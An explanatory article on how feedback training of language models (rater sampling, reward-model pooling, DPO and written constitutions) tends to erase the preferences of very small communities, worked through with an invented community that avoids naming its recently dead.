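# How feedback training of AI models treats the preferences of very small communities

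## What happens to one person's judgement when a model is trained on feedback?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict text. Prediction alone does not teach the model which of many plausible answers a person would want, so developers add a later phase called post-training. Much of this phase is feedback training, in which developers make the model more likely to give answers that people, or AI judges standing in for them, rate as better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

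People disagree about which answers are better, but feedback training usually produces one model for everybody, so the developer has to turn conflicting judgements into a single standard. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that where raters really do disagree, this step is a collective decision, much like an election, rather than a matter of statistical estimation. Some voters lose in an election, and the smallest groups have the most reason to ask how the votes are counted.

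In an invented community of 5,000 people, no one uses the names of the recently dead. For about a year after a death, members say or write "the carpenter" or "Ana's uncle" instead. Real peoples keep similar customs. A very small community is one whose members share norms and whose group share, meaning the fraction of the population they make up, is so low that an ordinary random sample would probably include none of them. This community is very small relative to the world's population of roughly eight billion, where its members are one in 1.6 million. A developer would have to pick about 1.1 million people at random from the whole world to have an even chance of including one member. It would not be very small in a country of one million, where the same 5,000 people are half a percent of the population and a random sample of about 140 gives the same even chance.

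### Collecting comparisons

Suppose one member, against those odds, takes a job in the rater pool, the people whose judgements of model answers the developer uses in training. She sees a prompt asking for a short newsletter notice about a retired teacher who died last week, along with two answers from the model. The first gives the teacher's name in its opening line, while the second uses "our former teacher" throughout. She picks the second. Her choice between two answers to the same prompt is one comparison.

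The dataset records the prompt, the answer she preferred and the answer she rejected, but not her reason or how strongly she felt. An objection to a breach of mourning therefore looks the same as a mild dislike of long sentences. If several raters judged the same pair, her choice may not enter the dataset. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting starts and discard the disagreement as noise.

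She also has little say over what she judges. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare the procedure to an ordinary election, where the options are few and fixed and a theorist can often assume that every voter ranks them all. A rater sees a tiny fraction of the endless possible prompts and answers, often starting from hand-picked prompts. Few raters see any given answer, and nothing guarantees that they will include the people with the strongest views on it. Our rater could work for months on cooking questions and spreadsheet formulas without seeing a death notice.

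### Fitting the reward model

The developer next needs something that can judge answers no rater has seen. This is the reward model, a second model that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

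$$P(y \text{ chosen over } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent. A lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95.

Fitting means adjusting the scores until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. In practice the developer minimises a total loss to which every comparison contributes one term, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one:

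$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

When the notice with the name leads by one point during training, the formula gives our rater's choice a probability of only 27 percent. Her comparison then adds 1.31 to the loss, while a comparison from somebody who chose the notice with the name adds 0.31. Unexpected choices also push harder on the scores. Hers pushes the gap in her direction with a force of 0.73 (the slope of the loss at that point), against 0.27 for each comparison on the other side. A lone dissenter therefore has more influence than any single opponent, but three opponents together outweigh her, with a combined force of 0.81.

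The formula's assumption that a single score function lies behind everybody's choices matters more for her than the leverage does. Halpern and colleagues write that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. Under this assumption, our rater's choice counts as an error, because the model has no way to represent a different norm. When developers fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons in this way, without recording who made them, the result is called a pooled reward model.

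The reward model's scores also have to carry over from the answers that raters judged to new answers, from the chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the rater pool to the public. A single comparison is a poor guide for this. The name-free notice may also have been shorter, warmer or less formal, and one comparison can't show that the missing name was the reason for the rater's choice. To isolate the effect of the name, the reward model would need many pairs that differ in the name and little else, judged by people who care about the name.

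### Training the policy

Now the developer returns to the language model. Seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, it is called a policy, written $\pi$. Training raises the average score of its answers while charging a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

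KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The penalty exists because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint can end up far from anything the raters saw. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. (Many papers use the same letter the other way round, for the weight of the penalty itself.) If the policy could take any shape at all, the best one would be

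$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

The new probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

The exponential can make a response with a slightly lower reward very rare. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either notice, and the one with the name scores one point higher. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model still writes the name-free notice 27 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 5, it does so only 0.7 percent of the time, even though the raters' views are the same. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

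A low starting probability also makes it harder for training to produce the preferred answer. If the starting model writes a name-free notice once in a million attempts and names the teacher in nearly all the others, the two become equally likely only when the score gap in the name-free notice's favour, multiplied by $\beta$, reaches about 14. In practice the change is harder to achieve than the formula implies, because training works on answers the model produces, and an answer that never appears is never scored.

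Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO rearranges the last formula so that an answer's score becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels. The developer can then put the log ratios straight into the loss and train the policy on the comparisons in one step. This changes very little for our rater, because her choice still enters the loss as one anonymous term in a sum.

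### AI judges and written constitutions

By 2026, human comparisons are only part of the feedback at the leading companies. Much of the rest comes from a constitution, a written set of principles that developers train a model to follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new one in January 2026 and uses it at several stages of training. Claude models write training conversations from it and rank possible responses, as our rater did. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers on outside data platforms who still help with "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

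OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company trains its models towards this document and measures them against it. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final wording. Public feedback has prompted many of the revisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reinforcement learning teaches its models to reason before they answer, and that this reasoning lets them follow specific written policies. The data sources listed in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) include synthetic data from three earlier GPT models, material from vendors and experienced professionals, and some user interactions. The list does not mention raters or comparisons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* still includes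 the general category "human-preference data" in post-training, as does a later disclosure about Gemini (Google, 2026).

In these accounts of training, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the proportion of human to AI judgements or says where its raters come from. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weight a single human comparison now carries in a leading model. It probably carries less than it did when people did nearly all the rating.

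That may or may not be a loss for a very small community. A principle can protect a group of any size, so one sentence asking a model to respect a user's mourning customs could do more for the 5,000 than any realistic number of raters, provided the AI judge recognises the custom when it comes up. But somebody has to write that sentence. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself produced by aggregating principles, and that somebody must still use discretion when the principles conflict. The people with that discretion are mostly company staff, along with outside experts and, in some projects, members of the public.

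### Where the community's preference can drop out

The custom can fail to reach the finished model at four points. The developer may never ask a member. The model may never produce a name-free answer for anyone to choose. Other people's comparisons may outweigh the members' own. Finally, the people who write the constitution may leave the principle out or never hear of it.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the next. If a developer hires fifty members of the community but both notices on the screen name the teacher, all fifty have to choose between two wrong answers, and their comparisons give information about tone and length but not about the custom. If the developer then adds name-free answers by hand, the fifty members' choices still go into a sum with everyone else's. And if the reward model picks up the custom anyway, an AI judge applying a principle about clear and complete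 information may still mark the name-free notice down.

Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal any of this. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. Four-fifths of one group choose option A, as do one-fifth of the other, and a model swaps the two groups' preferences. Its overall figures still match the population's, with 50 percent choosing each option. With groups this large, errors have to cancel out to stay hidden. That isn't necessary for a community that makes up one in 1.6 million of the population, because a model could be wrong about every member on every question and the population-wide percentages would move by less than one part in a million.

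### Two things the community might want

So far "the preference" could have meant a preference about how the model treats one member or about what it tells everyone. A member may want the model to avoid the names of the dead when it talks with her. The community may also want the model not to give the names of its recently dead to anyone.

Different answers for different users can satisfy the preference about treatment. The member gets a notice that omits the dead person's name, a user elsewhere gets the usual kind, and neither loses anything. Wu and Bodhwani call this ability steerable pluralism, meaning that the model responds faithfully to a stated perspective or value. They distinguish it from two other aims that would help her much less. Under distributional pluralism, a model reproduces how often each answer occurs in a population, so a model that matched the world perfectly would follow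 her community's way of writing in about one in 1.6 million notices. Under Overton pluralism, a model covers the range of views that people hold on an issue. It might then mention that some communities avoid the names of the dead, but she wants it to follow the custom when it writes her notice.

OpenAI's Model Spec can accommodate a preference like this. It separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which are the model's best guess when nobody has said otherwise. Naming the deceased in a death notice looks like a default, so our member can switch it off by asking. But she has to ask, and OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation. Guessing from a user's background isn't safe either. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond to a demographic label with a stereotype instead of what people in the group actually prefer.

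Only a general rule can satisfy a preference about what a model tells everyone. Suppose the community does not want its dead named, and a journalist abroad asks who died when a ferry sank near its harbour. No setting on a member's account would affect the reply. A default against naming the dead would not be enough either, because the journalist could override it in one sentence. The community would need something closer to a hard rule, but OpenAI reserves rules that could limit intellectual freedom for cases where it believes they are necessary for its broad range of users and developers.

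Such a rule could be narrow. At a death rate of eight per thousand, a community of 5,000 loses about forty people a year, so the rule would cover about forty names at a time. Someone would have to keep a list of those names and send it to the developer, which is awkward to ask of people who do not write such names down.

When our rater chose the name-free notice, she may have meant "write this way for me" or "write this way for anyone", but the dataset stores the same three items in either case. The reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so whatever the model learns from her applies to every user who sends a similar request, unless the prompt happens to describe the user. Feedback training with a pooled reward model therefore treats a preference about her own conversations as a preference about everyone's, and weighs it against everyone else's preferences.

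For some questions, a model cannot avoid choosing between conflicting preferences. If one of the people on the ferry had married into the community, his parents in another country might want his name in every account of the sinking. Giving different users different answers would let his parents read the name and spare his widow from reading it, but it would not meet her community's request that nobody be told.

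## Are very small communities, and the answers they would prefer, in the data at all?

The 5,000 people in the example can directly influence a reward model only if at least one of them is a rater and is shown an answer that follows the custom. Both are unlikely, because the best-documented rater pools range from a few dozen people to a few thousand, and the answers shown to raters tend to be similar.

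### Who has rated model answers

Early raters were small groups of contractors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, includes a survey of 21 raters, who were more likely to be White and American. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 people through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered the demographic survey in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About half identified as Southeast Asian, and none chose the Indigenous category. At least 96 percent of the data was in English. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

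Anthropic's pool from the same period was even narrower. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, plus some freelancers from Upwork. At one stage roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80 percent of the data, so the number of workers overstates how many people had much influence on it.

Later commercial pools of raters are harder to describe. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no further information about raters for GPT-4 or later work. The best evidence now comes from datasets that researchers built to be more diverse.

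One of these is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire study participants. The participants were born in 75 countries, and most of them scored answers from 21 language models in live conversations. In the UK and the US, the researchers used samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, each in a country with more than one eligible worker. Everyone had to speak English, and the pool still leaned White, Western and educated.

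*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Community Alignment Dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A data-labelling company hired the raters in two waves in 2025, with the second wave targeted at groups that were under-represented in the first. Even so, only two of the 703 Brazilian raters (0.3 percent) were Indigenous, although Brazil has more than 300 Indigenous peoples.

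### The odds of reaching one member

If a group's share of the population is $s$ and a developer picks $n$ raters at random, the chance of missing the group entirely is

$$(1-s)^n \approx e^{-ns}$$

If a community has 5,000 members in a world of 8.2 billion people, a random pool of 1,000 raters has about a 0.06 percent chance of including at least one of them. The same odds would apply to the panels of roughly 1,000 people that have helped to write principles for models, if organisers drew them at random from the whole world. A pool would need about 4.9 million raters to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one member.

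The table shows the chance that a pool of people includes at least one member of a group, for groups that make up different shares of the population. The pool sizes are those of InstructGPT, a panel of 1,000, the Community Alignment Dataset and a 15,000-person survey that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside that dataset.

| Group share | 40 raters | 1,000 raters | 3,603 raters | 15,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
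| 5,000 people in 8.2 billion | 0.002% | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.04% | 1% | 3.5% | 14% |
| One in 1,000 | 4% | 63% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| One in 20 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A pool of 1,000 people misses a group that makes up one in a thousand about 37 percent of the time, but nearly always includes a group that makes up one in twenty. Most experiments on minorities in feedback training use groups at least as large as one in twenty. Because these groups are already in the data, the experiments can't show what happens to a group that is missing from it.

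Recruiting within one country improves the odds of including someone from a very small community, but they can still be low. If all 5,000 members of the community lived in Brazil, which has about 213 million people, a random sample of 703 Brazilians would have a 1.6 percent chance of including at least one of them.

A single member would also be a very small sample. The median rater in the Community Alignment Dataset made 67 comparisons, and hardly any of those would concern people who had recently died. A developer recruiting at random worldwide would need about 82 million raters to expect fifty members among them.

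### Does a representative sample help?

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how the choice of raters affects who is well served. They drew a small panel from the American or British sample and selected the language model that its members rated highest on average. They then treated that model as the one everybody would get, and looked at how different parts of the population had rated it. They repeated the draw many times with representative panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with panels of 100 who were all men, all white or all 45 and over.

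Larger representative panels generally picked better models than smaller ones. In the American sample, all-male panels served the population worse than representative panels of the same size. All-white panels picked models that scored higher across the whole population than those picked by representative panels, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panels, even though non-white people were worse off.

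These are large groups, and the panels were choosing among 21 finished models, a much coarser decision than training one. The lesson about representative sampling barely applies to a very small community. If panels of 100 people were drawn representatively from the whole world, about six in every 100,000 panels would include a member of the 5,000-person community. Replacing a skewed panel with a representative one therefore helps the community only where its members want the same things as a larger group that the new panel adds.

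### Filters on who gets in and whose judgements survive

Real rater pools aren't random samples, and most of the ways they differ from one make a small, remote community less likely to be represented. Hiring platforms serve only some countries and languages, and nobody outside them can be picked, however large the pool grows. Anthropic tried international workers on Mechanical Turk in 2022 and went back to Americans because spot checks suggested lower quality, although *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this was not a systematic study. In the Community Alignment Dataset, raters read their instructions and wrote their explanations in English, whatever the language of the conversation, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may not represent populations where nobody speaks English. Raters over 55 also had so much trouble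 with the software that they needed help by video call, which matters if a community's elders know its customs best.

If barriers like these make a member ten times less likely than the average person to be eligible, a 95 percent chance requires 49 million raters instead of 4.9 million. Outsiders can't tell how high the language barrier was for most datasets. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to audit 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 research papers on language technology, and found the raters' language proficiency reported in only 24 percent of them. The audit covers published research, so it is little evidence about companies' private pools.

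Screening for agreement is another barrier. To catch raters who click without reading, developers can check whether a rater agrees with someone they trust. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly by their agreement with its own researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), researchers checked at least a tenth of the judgements in each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90 percent of those.

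Whether OpenAI's screening of raters is a fault depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets the screening as a way to extend the designers' own preferences, and the InstructGPT researchers did write that "we are aligning to our preferences". On that view, a rater who disagrees with the researchers is doing the job badly. If raters are instead meant to represent the public, the screening discards the information they were hired to provide.

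A single unusual custom probably wouldn't get our rater rejected. Suppose she agrees with the researchers on 85 percent of ordinary comparisons and never on those about naming the dead. She falls below 75 percent only if comparisons about naming the dead make up at least about 12 percent of the test. A rater whose norms differ on many subjects is more likely to be rejected, and a batch made up mostly of death notices would fail the 90 percent rule.

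*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three standard filters that use raters' patterns of answers to identify unreliable ones. The tests used two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers by other means, 19 of 123 raters in one and 40 of 207 in the other. The filters often removed people who disagreed and left spammers in. Once they had removed more than about 5 percent of raters, the average answer drifted away from what the genuine raters thought.

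This happened because the methods target the wrong behaviour. Most spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most popular option often agrees with other people, so a filter based on agreement can rate that person above a sincere dissenter. Two datasets are limited evidence, though, and neither includes comparisons between model answers or a test on a group nearly as small as the 5,000.

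Screening doesn't have to select for agreement with researchers. Anthropic's 2022 team judged its workers mainly by the quality of their conversations with the model, and kept them even though they agreed with its researchers only about 63 percent of the time. The Community Alignment team removed more than 350 people for failing several quality checks, but its attention tests offered one relevant answer among several absurd ones, such as a recipe in reply to a request for a school essay, so a person with rare norms could pass them as easily as anyone else.

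Majority voting can remove the judgement of a rater from a small community even after she has passed screening. When three raters judge each pair and the dataset keeps only the winner, members of a small group outvote the others only if at least two of the three raters belong to it. If the group makes up a share $s$ of raters and the three are chosen at random, the chance of this is $3s^2 - 2s^3$, or about $3s^2$ when $s$ is small. A group of 20 percent therefore wins about one disputed pair in ten, and a group of one in a thousand wins about three in a million.

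*NUTMEG* (2025) simulates a minority that supplied a quarter as much data as the majority. As the two groups disagreed more often, standard ways of combining labels stayed accurate about the majority's view but became less accurate about the minority's. The NUTMEG method, which looks for systematic disagreement between groups, recovered both views. But it needs enough minority raters on each item to distinguish real disagreement from spam, and a group with one rater can't supply them. PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset keep each person's judgement separate instead of taking a majority vote.

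Published statistics can also hide a small group by merging it into a larger one. The Community Alignment Dataset sorts its 1,192 Indian raters into Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and "Other", and its French raters into immigrants and non-immigrants. Privacy is a good reason for coarse categories, since a table row with one person in it might identify her. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes an early Google chatbot, gives its raters' demographics "subject to privacy considerations", but this is only indirect evidence that developers apply a minimum group size. Merging stops outsiders from finding out whether a particular community was among the raters, though it doesn't delete anyone's comparisons from training.

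### When none of the answers is right

If our rater got through all of this, she could ask for a death notice herself, since both PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset let people write some of their own prompts. But she would still have to choose among whatever answers the models produced.

Zhang and colleagues studied how varied those answers are. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of their five countries, and each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four possible answers. The researchers picked three of the answers by hand to express different values, and the fourth was the ordinary reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Most sets varied along one of two scales. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression.

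People in every country spread widely across both the secular and self-expression scales. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. That corner matched only 41 percent of the people's scores.

That figure may overstate how badly the models suit people. The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans did 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. That leaves only a few choices per person on each scale, so a person's average varies more than a model's average over all the prompts. Another measurement in the study avoids this problem and is closer to what a rater experiences. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one leaned traditional in only 15 percent of sets on average, and at least one leaned towards security in 30 percent.

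The researchers then tested whether training could pick up a preference from answers this similar. They took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge choose the answer that best expressed one value, such as tradition. This is like having raters who all want the same thing, so no majority could outvote that preference. They trained two Llama models on the choices and measured how often the judge found the trained model's answers closer to that value than the original model's, with 50 percent meaning no change.

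For traditional values, DPO on the smaller model scored 49 percent when the candidate answers were generated independently by a single model. It scored 56 percent with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models. Although the preference was unanimous, the model learned very little of it because the answers raters chose between differed so little.

To fix this, they asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", rather than drawing four answers independently. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a security-minded one rose from 30 to 53 percent. The DPO score for traditional values rose to 81 percent. The new sampling gave the highest score in 31 of the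 32 combinations of value, training method and model size they tried. They used it to produce the candidate answers for the Community Alignment Dataset.

It's less clear that this would produce a death notice without a name. A model could satisfy a request for diverse values with religious, secular, formal and light-hearted notices that all name the teacher. Zhang and colleagues argue that models already know about the values missing from their usual answers and only need prompting to express them. That is plausible for religion and tradition, which appear in much of the text that models learn from, but much less plausible for a custom that 5,000 people keep. A developer could get as many name-free notices as the raters needed by asking for them directly, but somebody would first have to tell the developer about the custom.

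## What does averaging do to a small group's preferences?

Suppose the developer has learned of the custom, the answers shown to raters include notices without names, and a few of the raters belong to the community. The community members' comparisons go into the same loss as everyone else's, and the reward model can give each notice only one score.

### What a pooled reward model fits

Take one prompt and two answers, the notice with the name and the name-free notice. Group $g$ makes a share $w_g$ of the comparisons between them and picks the notice with the name with probability $p_g$. Over many comparisons, that notice wins a fraction

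$$\bar{p} = \sum_g w_g\, p_g$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the same choice, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. The average loss per comparison is

$$-\bar{p}\,\log q - (1-\bar{p})\,\log(1-q)$$

This loss changes at the rate $q - \bar{p}$ as the gap widens, so it is lowest where $q = \bar{p}$. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive the same result, that a pooled reward model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares.

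These are shares of comparisons, which can differ a lot from shares of people. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) simulates two parties comparing the same three options, with one party supplying twice as many comparisons. Pooling the comparisons selected a different option from the one that wins when both parties count equally. For our community, the share that matters is its share of comparisons about naming the dead. If a dataset held only three comparisons of death notices and a member made one of them, she would have a third of the weight on that question, though the reward model's scores would also depend on what it had learned from similar prompts.

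### More than two answers

Scores can always match the win rate exactly when there are two answers, but not always when there are three. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. To match these win rates, A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. A pool of raters can produce such a loop even when each rater has a consistent ranking.

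Fitting then has to compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the compromise ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. To see why, note that at the lowest point of the loss, every answer $y$ satisfies

$$\sum_{y'} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}} = \sum_{y'} \bar{p}(y,y')$$

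The right-hand side adds up the answer's win rates, and the left-hand side rises with its score, so an answer with a higher Borda count always gets a higher score. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give any answer any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review by An and Du (2026), uses this result as a leading example of developers applying a voting rule without choosing it.

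Under Borda, the order of two answers can depend on a third. Suppose the notice with the name beats the name-free notice 60 percent of the time and a third notice 70 percent of the time, while the name-free notice beats the third 95 percent of the time. The notice with the name averages 65 percent and the name-free notice averages 67.5 percent, so the name-free notice scores higher even though it loses the direct contest.

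A small group has little control over how answers are ranked. If it makes a share $s$ of the comparisons on every pair, reversing all its choices changes each win rate and each Borda count by at most $s$. It can decide the order of two answers only if everyone else's choices leave them nearly tied.

The assumption that any answer can get any score also may not hold. Dong and colleagues point out that a reward model scores a numerical representation of the text, so two answers with the same representation get the same score, no matter how many comparisons favor one over the other. A finer representation removes this problem but exposes more loops that no scores can fit. On three real preference datasets, they often found the best fit at an intermediate level of detail. A modern reward model can surely represent whether a notice contains a name, but it is much less certain that it can represent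 the name as belonging to a recently dead member of one community of 5,000.

### When everybody else disagrees

Suppose all raters choose their own side 90 percent of the time. The community prefers the name-free notice and everyone else prefers the notice with the name. If the community makes 0.1 percent of the comparisons, the notice with the name wins

$$0.999 \times 0.9 + 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.8992$$

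of them, compared with 0.9 if the community had stayed away. Its lead in score falls from 2.197 to 2.188.

Policy training then multiplies that lead by $\beta$ and puts it in an exponent. Give the penalty a weight of 0.1, so that $\beta$ is 10, and let the starting model write either notice equally often. The odds in favour of the notice with the name become

$$\left(\frac{0.8992}{0.1008}\right)^{10} \approx 3.2 \text{ billion to one}$$

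Without the community, the odds against its preference would be 3.5 billion to one. With a penalty weight of 1, they would be about nine to one. Averaging therefore makes the community lose, and a weak penalty turns nine-to-one odds into a near-certain loss. These odds apply at the mathematical optimum, which developers don't reach if they stop training early.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and show that it can happen even with a perfect reward model. Their main concern is the starting model, whose probabilities carry over to the trained one. When they generated pairs of responses with two small language models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually gave one response nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even.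 The even start in the example above therefore gives the name-free notice a higher probability than it would usually have.

Their remedy changes the penalty so that the trained policy reproduces the reward model's choice probabilities. In our example, it would write the name-free notice 10.08 percent of the time. Of those percentage points, 9.99 come from people who usually prefer the other notice but chose this one, and 0.09 come from the community. The policy still produces the name-free notice sometimes, but a community member asking for a death notice would get one with the name nine times out of ten.

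### When nobody else minds

The community does better if other people are indifferent. Let its members always pick the name-free notice while everybody else picks at random. The name-free notice then wins

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2}$$

of the comparisons. This is more than half for any $s$ above zero, so with unlimited data the name-free notice gets the higher score, however small the community is.

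Real datasets are finite, and a win rate measured from $n$ comparisons varies by chance with a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For the community's effect of $s/2$ to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the developer needs

$$n \approx \frac{3.84}{s^2}$$

comparisons on this one question. That is 384 for a group with 10 percent of the comparisons and 3.84 million for a group with 0.1 percent. Even if all 233,319 comparisons in the Community Alignment Dataset had been about naming the dead, the preference would have stood out only for a group that made at least 0.4 percent of them.

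The table gives the results for both kinds of majority, with $\beta$ at 10 and an even starting model. The last column is calculated for a reward model that has learned the win rate exactly.

| Group's share of comparisons | Opposed majority: odds against the name-free notice after training | Indifferent majority: comparisons needed to detect the preference | Indifferent majority: how often the trained model omits the name |
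|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 million to 1 | 384 | 88% |
| 1% | 1.5 billion to 1 | 38,400 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 3.2 billion to 1 | 3.84 million | 50.5% |
| 5,000 people in 8.2 billion | 3.5 billion to 1 | about 10 trillion | 50.0003% |

Everyone else is also rarely exactly indifferent. If they chose the notice with the name 50.05 percent of the time, perhaps because it is slightly more informative, their choices would cancel out the opposing preference of a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the total.

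An experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues suggests that a minority's preference can lose out even when the majority hardly cares about the matter. They built a dataset from film reviews in which 80 percent of the simulated raters preferred positive text and hardly cared about length, while the other 20 percent preferred short text and hardly cared about sentiment. The language model they trained on the pooled comparisons (GPT-2) wrote very positive text and neglected brevity, although the majority's indifference to length should have let the 20 percent decide it. One likely reason is that a model can't always choose length and sentiment independently. If longer reviews have more room for praise, the model can gain more reward from the praise than it loses on length. The name-free notice could suffer in the same way if omitting the name made it harder to write the warm, specific notice that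 most raters like.

### When a few people care much more

Members of the community may also feel far more strongly about names than other people do. Suppose 99 people mildly prefer answer A and one strongly prefers answer B. Each chooses according to the Bradley–Terry curve, and the gap in value between the two answers is 0.1 for each of the 99 and 100 for the other person. The 99 pick A about 52.5 percent of the time and the other person practically never does, so A wins 52 percent of the comparisons. The reward model therefore gives A the higher score, even though the total preference for B is 100 and the total preference for A is only 9.9.

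The curve flattens, which limits how much a strong preference can count. Someone with a gap of 5 already picks B more than 99 percent of the time, so raising the gap to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot trained on users' comparisons of its answers. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students. Training on these comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which saves most users a little reading but could leave poorer students not knowing how to pay for college.

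They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons that don't record who made them, even with unlimited data. Ordinary fitting recovers it if disagreement is spread in the same way over all answers. A custom breaks that condition because members and non-members agree about most notices but differ sharply about those that include names.

Giving more weight to intense preferences has its own risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme views could be dangerous. Developers would also need a way to compare how strongly different people feel, and anyone who learned that strong feelings counted for more would have a reason to exaggerate.

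### How large does the mismatch get?

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower limit on how badly a pooled reward model fits a particular group. For a group with share $s$,

$$\text{mismatch} \;\geq\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-s)}{4D}$$

The mismatch is the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those of a model that represents the group alone. The term $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's choices differ from those of other groups, and $D$ is an upper bound on the size of the numerical features that describe an answer. A second theorem shows that the factor $\epsilon(1-s)$ also applies to the trained policy.

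The mixture formula explains where $1-s$ comes from. If $p_{\text{group}}$ and $p_{\text{others}}$ are the two sides' chances of picking an answer, then

$$\bar{p} - p_{\text{group}} = (1-s)\,(p_{\text{others}} - p_{\text{group}})$$

If a group supplies half the comparisons, the average falls halfway between its preference and everyone else's. If it supplies 1 percent, the average falls 99 percent of the way to everyone else's preference, and if it supplies 0.001 percent, 99.999 percent of the way. The bound therefore hardly changes between the last two cases, but it doubles when a group's distinctiveness doubles. Once a group is small, how badly the average fits it depends almost entirely on how much its members disagree with other people.

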